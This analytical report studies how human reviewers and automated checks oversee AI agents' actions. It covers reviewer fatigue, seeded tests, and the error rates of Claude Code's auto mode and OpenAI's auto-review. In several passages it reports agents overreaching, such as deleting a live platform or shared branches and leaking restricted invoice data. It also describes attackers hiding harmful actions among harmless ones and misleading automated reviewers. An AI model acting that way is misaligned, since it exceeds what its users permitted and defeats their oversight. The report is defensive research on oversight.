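With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the harmful ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%. Turan assigned a penalty of 50 to letting the worst actions run and a penalty of 1 to bothering the reviewer with a safe one. When the calculation ignored fatigue, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

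The model shows that a company can't assume more escalation is safer, but not how many requests a real person can handle. Turan assumed when fatigue starts, how fast it grows and where it levels off, rather than measuring these in people. Turan acknowledges that full escalation performs worse largely because of these assumptions. The model also assumes that a reviewer misses nothing in the first 25 requests, which is unrealistic, because people in the experiments on rare targets missed some from the start.

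The actions were also unusual. Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, so two thirds counted as harmful in the model. In a normal stream of requests, that share would be tiny, and the reviewer would spend most of their effort on harmless actions. That could make heavy escalation look even worse, or change the best escalation rate in ways the simulation did not test.

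Turan also examined whether reviewers would agree on what is risky. Three raters labelled each of the 125 actions as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The most relaxed rater called 87 actions safe, while the most cautious called only 45 safe.

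These raters were language models that Turan had told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, so some of the disagreement was built in, and the figure doesn't measure how much human reviewers differ. But if a company's own reviewers disagree about which actions are harmful, the company can't tell whether an approval was a mistake caused by overload or a considered decision. It should settle what counts as harmful before it measures reviewers' capacity.

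In another simulation, an attacker who surrounded a harmful action with harmless ones was more likely to get it approved when the system escalated most routine actions. Escalating fewer routine actions delayed this effect but did not prevent it.

### Two hundred requests or forty

Turan's formula can also compare ways of organising the work. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day, the reviewer's capacity is 25, and the harmful actions are spread evenly through the day.

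If one reviewer checks all 200, their reliability adds up as follows:

- Reviews 1 to 25: 25 × 100% = 25
- Reviews 26 to 65: 40 reviews at an average of 59% = 23.6
- Reviews 66 to 200: 135 × 20% = 27

Dividing the total, 75.6, by 200 gives an average reliability of about 38%. If ten of the actions are harmful, the reviewer stops about four.

Now suppose that a filter escalates only 40 actions to the reviewer and misses 10% of harmful actions. The reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 and an average of 84% among the other 15, or 94% overall. Together, the filter and the reviewer stop about 85% of harmful actions (0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846).

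Hiring more reviewers works too:

| Arrangement | Reviews per person | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no filter | 200 | 38% |
| Two reviewers who share the work, no filter | 100 | 56% |
| Four reviewers who share the work, no filter | 50 | 87% |
| One reviewer, with the filter | 40 | 85% |

On these assumptions, the filter helps about as much as three extra people. It would still be better than sending everything to one reviewer unless it missed about 60% or more of the harmful actions.

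The filter's advantage depends on the reviewer being overloaded. A reviewer with a capacity above about 155 would catch more by checking all 200 actions alone than by working with the filter, because the filter's 10% miss rate would then be a larger problem than overload. A company therefore can't tell whether a filter will make it safer without knowing its reviewers' capacity.

The timing of harmful actions also matters. A reviewer without a filter catches all of them if they come among the first 25 reviews, but only 20% if they all come after the 65th. This supports OWASP's advice to put the riskiest requests first, provided the ranking is accurate. Timing may also explain why Turan's simulation let 57% of harmful actions through with full escalation, rather than the 52% expected from an even spread. The harmful actions probably came somewhat later in the list.

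### What users do when there are too many prompts

In Turan's model, a tired reviewer keeps reviewing badly. Real users often change the settings so that the requests stop coming. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's permission prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, and it has published figures on how users avoid them. As of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt.
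- 62% had at some point either bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the second kind of rule permits nearly everything the first does. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of all users had given the agent almost unlimited permission to run commands in the first case, and about a quarter in the second.

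These figures do not prove that the users were reckless. Someone may reasonably bypass the prompts on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value. The 62% also combines people who switched off every prompt with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single command. Anthropic was replacing most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they fail. But Gusto, one of the companies it cites, says its engineers were moving towards bypassing permission checks because of fatigue.

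A low number of approval requests is not necessarily a good sign. The agent may be proposing few risky actions, or someone may have set the software to stop requesting approval, and the approval log looks the same in both cases. An assessor can tell them apart by comparing the number of approvals with the number of deletions, payments or releases in the target system's own records. If the database shows 90 deletions by the agent and the approval log shows 30, then 60 ran without review.

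Banning broad rules without reducing the number of prompts will probably fail, because people will look for another way to get their work done. It is better to both remove the prompts for actions that don't need approval and prevent users from switching off the rest.

### The Maven targeting system

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has raised the question of overload where mistakes kill people. The US military used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform that runs on Palantir software. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. That averages at least one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month.

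Former officials cited by O'Connor think the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system used this way will produce many targets for people to check.

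Much of the dispute concerns a strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157, and cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the role of AI remains unresolved.

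Even if Petraeus is right, that would not show the oversight was adequate, because a person can make the final decision without the time or information to make it well.

But the published figures don't show that overload caused the strike either, because nobody outside the military knows the load per reviewer. If 20 people had shared the first 1,000 targets equally, each would have had 50. Among 200 people, each would have had five. Planners may also have approved many of the targets weeks before the war, with plenty of time for each. To judge the workload, an investigator would need to know:

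- how many people reviewed targets, and over what period
- how long they spent on each one
- how many of the recommended targets they rejected
- what they could see about the age and source of the intelligence

The last point could matter more than the workload. If the record the reviewers saw still described the school as a military site, a rested reviewer with plenty of time might have approved it too.

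The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could catch outdated records that people in a hurry are likely to miss. But reviewers then rely on one AI system to check what another has proposed, and the checks do not by themselves reduce the number of targets each person must judge. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, also found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI in Somalia reduced harm.

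### Setting the limits

A company can estimate how many requests its reviewers can handle from the time a careful review takes. Suppose three people review an accounts agent's payments, a careful check against the purchase order and account history takes six minutes, and each person can spare 90 minutes a day. The team can then review 45 requests a day, 15 each. If the agent sends 70 on the last day of the month, the team can't carefully review 25 of them that day. The company can hold those until the next day, find two more reviewers, or reduce the number of payments that need approval, for example by delaying small ones so that staff can still cancel them.

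Each reviewer has time for at most fifteen requests, and their attention may run out sooner. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. The company should start below fifteen and raise the number only if tests show that the catch rate doesn't fall.

The limit should apply to each person across all the agents they oversee, and it should count minutes as well as requests. If it counts only requests, a developer can meet it by combining 100 deletions into one request, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Combining requests is reasonable when the actions are alike and the reviewer can check the whole list, as with deleting 20 expired test accounts.

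The software can enforce a minimum review time by keeping the "approve" button inactive for as long as it takes to read the request. The "reject" button should work at once so that reviewers can stop an obvious mistake without waiting. The delay prevents a reviewer from approving 40 requests in a minute, but it doesn't ensure that they read them. If most approvals arrive within a second of the button becoming active, the reviewer is probably just waiting for it.

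Turan's formula can't help plan breaks, because it assumes the reviewer never recovers. The company could divide the 90 minutes into two sessions with a break between them, and compare the catch rate at the end of the first with the rate at the start of the second. If the rate doesn't improve, the break is too short or tiredness isn't causing the misses. The software should close the queue when a session ends, because a conscientious reviewer with eight requests left will be tempted to finish them and will give them the least attention.

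When the queue is full, the software should refuse any further action that needs approval. IMDA recommends the same when no reviewer is available, and a reviewer who has reached the day's limit is effectively unavailable. The software should tell the agent that the action did not run, block repeated attempts, alert the person responsible for staffing, and record every refusal. If refusals happen at the end of each month, the company has too few reviewers or too many actions that need them.

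Refusing a request can leave a supplier unpaid or delay a security fix by a day. An attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop, could also fill the queue and stop legitimate work. Giving each agent its own share of the queue limits that damage, because an agent that floods its own share cannot use up the others'. For urgent cases, the company can name a second reviewer who is on call and has not spent the day approving requests. That person needs the same evidence and the same minimum time as any other reviewer. If nobody suitable is on call, the action should wait, even when the agent describes it as urgent.

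## Testing whether reviewers catch harmful actions

To set a sensible workload limit, an organisation needs to know what share of harmful requests its reviewers stop, and ordinary approval records do not contain that figure. The most direct way to measure it is a seeded test, in which the organisation places a harmless imitation of a harmful request among the real ones and records what the reviewer does. Seeded tests take some effort to set up, so organisations may be inclined to rely instead on figures their approval software already collects.

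### What override rates and response times can show

IMDA suggests two indicators. A low override rate, meaning that reviewers reject or change few of the proposed actions, may be a sign that they approve without thinking. A short response time may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests, or 1%, are harmful. Three very different reviewers could produce these records:

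| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects ten requests over trivial details | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

The perfect reviewer's override rate differs from the inattentive reviewer's by only one percentage point and is the same as the fussy reviewer's. Over a shorter period, even the one-point difference can disappear. There is a 13% chance that none of 200 requests is harmful (0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134), in which case the perfect reviewer approves everything, as the inattentive one does.

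A high override rate can mislead too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests and then saw the agent continue another way. The session's log would make the reviewer look strict, although the agent may have achieved the same result anyway.

Response times are just as ambiguous, because people may decide faster when the interface improves. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave one group of reviewers a log of the agent's steps in time order and another group the same facts organised around the consequence of the action. The second group took a median of 33 seconds, compared with 39 for the first, and approved slightly fewer harmful requests. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface also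 helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Both figures are more useful when an organisation tracks them over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who spend no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. They also propose recording whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Each of these signs is a reason to run a test soon, though none proves that a reviewer is missing anything.

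Comparing reviewers' decisions helps if the software assigns requests to them at random. IMDA recommends looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. If three people reject about 2% of requests and a fourth rejects 0.2%, someone should find out why. The fourth may be careless, or may be the only one who understands the system well enough not to reject harmless requests.

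Good work on a related task is also weak evidence that a reviewer will catch harmful actions. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. An engineer with an excellent code review record therefore still needs to be tested on reviewing actions.

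### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The largest published test of this kind accompanied Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about Claude Code's automated check. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

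Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through, which is where the organisation would need them most.

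With so many testers, chance has little effect on the main result. The standard error of the catch rate is √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053), or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16%. This interval accounts only for chance in which testers took part, not for how much the catch rate would differ among other people doing other work.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but differences between testers may also contribute. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may be the ones who reach the fiftieth, which would explain some of the decline.

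Because each session contained only one dangerous command, the results also can't show whether one tester in seven would catch nearly every such command or each tester would catch about one in seven. An organisation could solve the first problem by choosing better reviewers, but not the second.

There are several reasons why 13.6% may be too low for a company's own staff:

- The testers did not know the code, so they had little sense of what a normal command would look like.
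- They had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a destructive command in somebody else's test environment is less reckless than approving it on a live system.
- They had a coding task to finish, whereas a dedicated reviewer has only the requests to attend to.
- All of them did one kind of work, so the result may not apply to payments or emails.

Other features may have made the test easier than real work, since the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew that someone was watching. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and its announcement omits the commands and the number of harmless requests the testers rejected. The miss rate is still too high to dismiss, because a company's reviewers could catch three times the share that the testers caught and still miss almost 60% of dangerous commands.

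Anthropic itself still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is compatible with the result, because someone who reviews three changes a week to a database they are responsible for is in a very different position from a tester on the sixtieth prompt. But the study offers no evidence that such a person does better.

### Results from other experiments

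No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and participants in the two most similar studies did much better. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Many of the malicious requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send that file to the auditor, who was an approved recipient.

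With a conventional prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the malicious requests. The share rose to 57% when they also saw the exact details of the call, 68% with the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps, and 76% when the screen combined those facts into a statement of the consequence. The last improvement could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each version.

The volunteers also rejected more of the harmless requests as the screens improved, from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the best one. In a real queue, perhaps 1% of requests are harmful. Out of 1,000 requests, a reviewer with the best prompt would then stop 7 or 8 harmful ones and about 140 harmless ones. Reviewers who stopped so many harmless requests would probably become more lenient and catch fewer harmful ones too.

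Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people with no professional software background. One group of 34 approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the group blocked 59.6% of these. That figure slightly understates their vigilance, because nearly everyone allowed one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without it, they blocked 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

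Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and so received about 11 prompts instead of 18. Its members mostly chose "ask", then approved 67% of the unrequested actions put to them, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The comparison is imperfect because the groups did not see exactly the same prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that a lighter workload makes people stricter.

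*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Of 303 people who worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, only 8.6% noticed the deception. Like Anthropic's testers, these participants were using the agents to get a task done, not judging a series of requests.

| Study | Participants | What they were doing | Harmful or unwanted share | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
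| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Coding with an agent | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Judging requests | 50% | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 34 people who judged every action | Supervising an assistant | 39% | 59.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people | Completing tasks with a compromised agent | An attack built into the task | 8.6% noticed |

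People did best when judging requests was their only task and bad requests were common. That fits the experiments on rare targets, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap is due to rarity. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of a particular company's catch rate.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used seeded tests for at least two decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If not, staff examine the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners who detect too few of the projected items.

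The best evidence that the scores reflect screeners' ability to find real items comes from a European airport where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million projected items in four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared those scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

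But screeners detected a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, which they caught 79% of the time on average. A seeded test can therefore help an organisation compare reviewers or follow a trend, but real attacks will probably succeed more often than the seeded ones.

One cause could be that projected items sometimes look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 such images to 83 professional screeners. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. They estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, because most images did not have it.

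The choice of bag mattered far more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the bags with simple contents, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would presumably hide a weapon in a cluttered bag.

It is less clear whether the technique makes screeners better at their job. Airports hope that more frequent targets and regular feedback will keep screeners alert. Scores rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or grown familiar with the images.

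### Designing seeded tests for an agent's requests

An organisation should base its test cases on real incidents, starting with its own near misses, so that the tests reflect what agents and attackers actually do. Each incident can provide an easy case and a hard one:

| Incident | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Grigorev's agent deletes a live platform along with some duplicates | The live database is the first item on the deletion list | The live database is item 31 of 40 |
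| An agent told to "clean up old branches" deletes every remote branch that matches a pattern | The list includes the main branch | The list has 12 abandoned branches and one with a colleague's unfinished work |
| A fraudster changes a supplier's bank details | The new account is in a country where the supplier has no business | The new account looks ordinary, and nobody has phoned to confirm the change |

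A hard test case must still be solvable. Before using one, the organisation should give it to a knowledgeable colleague who has plenty of time but only the information the reviewer will see. If the colleague can't find the problem, the request needs better evidence, and testing reviewers with it would be pointless.

The set also needs unusual requests that are harmless, such as a payment to a new account that the supplier has confirmed by phone. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything odd. Airports have trouble measuring false alarms because their systems don't separate them from bags that screeners rightly stop for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

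A test must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic ensured this by changing what the tester saw but not the underlying command. But with this method, a reviewer who rejects the test also blocks a genuine action, so the agent has to ask again. The alternative is to add a separate, invented request. The program that carries out approved actions should recognise this request by a hidden label and discard it, and should hold no credential that would work on the target. Before the tests are used, someone should approve every test case in a copy of the system to check that nothing runs.

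A reviewer's response to a test can also cause trouble. Someone who spots a fraudulent account number may phone the supplier or freeze all payments to it. The software should reveal that a request was a test as soon as the reviewer rejects it. Someone who knows the test schedule should also be reachable in case the reviewer acts before rejecting the request.

The software should send the tests at random times, because reviewers will soon notice a test that comes every Friday morning. Easy and hard cases should be spread evenly across a shift. If all the hard cases came late in the day, the organisation could not tell whether reviewers missed them because they were tired or because the cases were hard. With enough tests at the fifth, tenth and fifteenth request of the day, it can see whether fifteen a day is too many. The tests also take time to review, so they count towards the daily limit.

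For each test, the organisation should record the reviewer's decision, the reason for it, how long it took and how far into the shift it was made. The reason matters because a reviewer may reject a fraudulent payment over a wrong invoice date without noticing the fraudulent account number, and would miss the same fraud if the date were correct. Reviewers should sometimes have to explain approvals too. The organisation should also decide in advance how to count a reviewer who asks for more information instead of approving or rejecting.

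When a reviewer misses a test case, someone should go through it with them the same day and ask what they looked at. If several people miss the same case, the problem is probably hard to see on the screen. If one person misses cases only towards the end of a session, shorter sessions may help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining after missed tests. The software should also wait before giving the next test, because people tend to be unusually careful just after learning of a mistake.

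Seeding test requests among real ones can change the behaviour it measures. If 3% of requests are tests, the reviewer sees bad requests more often and may become more alert. The measured catch rate is then that of a reviewer who expects tests, and it may not hold if the organisation stops testing. Running all the tests in one afternoon would be quicker, but bad requests would be even more common during that time, and reviewers would know they were being tested.

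### Consent, trust and recognisable tests

Reviewers should know that they are being tested, what the organisation records and who can see the results, but not when a test is coming. Threat image projection produced useful scores even though the airport's screeners knew it was monitoring them. Reviewers would probably find out about secret testing after the first debrief, and those who felt deceived would have less reason to report their own mistakes.

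Mitchell and colleagues warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. A reviewer whose bonus depends on these tests has a reason to look for planted errors instead of harmful actions.

Another objection to punishing individuals is that their scores may be based on too few tests to be reliable. In psychological testing, reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 projected items per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a person's job, which took between 159 and 324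 items per half-year. A reviewer who handles 15 requests a day, 3% of them tests, would see about 56 tests in six months.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, similarly advise airports to pool data, use a large and representative library of items, and account for some items being harder to spot than others. An organisation with three reviewers can learn something about the team's overall performance in a few months. It should use individual results mainly to decide who needs help.

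Reviewers may learn to recognise tests if the same invented supplier keeps appearing, or if test requests lack the small untidy details of real ones. The organisation can check by occasionally showing reviewers a list of old requests and asking which were tests. If they guess much better than chance, the test cases need replacing. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones when the average detection rate approaches 90%, because above that level the test can hardly distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

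Airports still need covert tests with real objects. Buser and colleagues explain that screeners who see threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was present. Covert tests also cover manual searches, which projected images cannot test. Similarly, an authorised colleague could test an accounts agent by sending a forged invoice to the usual address, with the payment blocked at the bank. This would test the agent, any automated filter and the reviewer together. A few such exercises a year would show whether the seeded tests are too easy.

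### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches a share c of harmful requests and each test is independent of the others. The chance of catching two in a row is c × c, and the chance of catching n in a row is cⁿ. To show that the reviewer does better than a required rate, the organisation needs a run of catches so long that someone who only just met that rate would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

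cⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(c), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(c)

For a required catch rate of 95%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the reviewer must catch 59 out of 59. For 99%, it is 298.1, so they must catch 299 out of 299. A similar calculation gives the number of tests needed if the organisation decides beforehand to allow one miss:

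| Required catch rate | Tests needed with no miss | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A reviewer who misses one of 59 harmful requests has shown, at 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least about 92%, which is not enough evidence for 95%. The reviewer may still be adequate, because someone who truly catches 98% of harmful requests has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 tests without a miss (0.98⁵⁹ = 0.304). A longer series that allows for a miss is fairer to good reviewers.

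After a reviewer misses a harmful action, the organization must not discard the result and repeat the series until the reviewer happens to pass. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 94% has less than a 3% chance of catching all 59 test actions in one series, but about a 23% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A new series is justified if the review arrangement has materially changed, for example because the request now shows when a supplier's account number last changed. The results should then describe only the new arrangement.

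Easy cases can make any of these numbers misleading. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. If four in five tests are easy, the reviewer's expected score is 89%. If four in five real attacks are hard, the same reviewer will stop only 60% of them. The organisation should report easy and hard cases separately. To show a 95% catch rate for hard cases, the reviewer must catch 59 hard cases without a miss, however many easy ones they have caught.

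Pooling the results of several people has a similar weakness. If three reviewers split 59 tests and catch them all, the result supports a 95% catch rate for the team. But each has caught only about 20, which supports an individual rate of only 86%, so one could be noticeably weaker than the others. Repeating one case with small changes doesn't help either, because a reviewer who has learned the answer will keep getting it right.

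The required catch rate also determines how long the tests will take. If 3% of requests are tests, the three people who together review 45 payments a day will complete 59 tests in about 44 working days and 299 in about 221, or most of a year. Testing one reviewer to the 99% standard would take about 660 working days. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model, and the requests may look quite different from those in the first tests.

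## Adding automated checks or withholding the action

If tests show that a reviewer misses too many harmful requests, and a better screen or a lighter workload doesn't help enough, the organisation has to add an automated check, use the check instead of the reviewer for some requests, or stop the agent from taking the action at all.

### Where to put the check

How much an automated check helps depends on where it sits. Suppose a check misses 10% of harmful actions, a reviewer misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

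| Arrangement | A harmful action gets through if | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | the reviewer misses it | 20% |
| Filter: the check lets some actions run and sends the rest to the reviewer | either of them misses it | 28% |
| Second barrier: the check and the reviewer must both approve | both miss it | 2% |
| Replacement: the check decides alone | the check misses it | 10% |
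| Denial: the agent lacks the permission | the agent finds another route | Close to 0% |

The filter does worst here because it adds a new way for harm to get through (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28). To make up for this, the lighter workload would have to cut the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to below about 11%.

An automated check can go before or after the human reviewer. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the check blocks nine of them, putting it first leaves the reviewer to find one among 991. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the reviewer may do worse than without the check. If the check goes second, the reviewer still sees all ten, but spends time on requests that the software would have blocked anyway. This order also gives the organisation a possible reviewer error to investigate, at no extra cost, whenever the check blocks something the reviewer has approved.

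Denying an action is simplest when the software can recognise it from the command or its target. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. Those controls cover 16.6% of the rules according to a classifier, and labels from human annotators suggested a lower figure. Applying "Never commit secrets", for instance, requires checking what a file contains, which permission rules don't do. To enforce such a rule, an organisation needs to scan the files with a program or keep the secrets where the agent can't reach them.

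### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of software replacing the human reviewer for most actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default from version 2.1.283. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that this applies to every plan, while scripted runs still start with manual approval. An organisation that wants people to approve actions must therefore choose manual approval, which its administrators can enforce for everyone.

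In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, an action passes through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and narrow commands that the user has already permitted.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because developers can review them in the project's version history.
3. A language model makes a fast yes-or-no decision on everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
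4. If the fast check objects, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so instructions planted in a web page can't influence it directly. Without that output, it can't be used to check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspected planted instructions.

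When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person. If nobody is available, it ends the run. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the check is designed never to approve. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

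### The first error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

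The slower check reviews only the actions the fast one has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot catch any that the fast check missed. It cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 but also released some harmful actions. That may be a sensible trade-off for everyday coding. For the few actions that nobody can undo, an organisation could accept the extra false alarms and have a person review everything the fast check flags.

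The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for software to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without saying that the agent was allowed to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The person who gave the instruction has an advantage over any check in judging consent, because they know what they meant.

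Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the check with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than ordinary agent behaviour, so the 7% is not an update to the earlier 17%.

OpenAI built a similar check for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. The check approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. The check denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach.

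OpenAI's documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it doesn't widen what the agent may do inside the sandbox. The feature changes who approves an action, but not which actions need approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the automated reviewer into approving commands, and that harm an agent does inside the sandbox never comes up for review.

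### Auto mode against manual approval in real use

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode and manual approval, based on sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

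The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm, and the safety software flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, the share would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode.

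Using a model as the grader could also favour auto mode. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check, it will tend to miss the harmful actions the check allowed.

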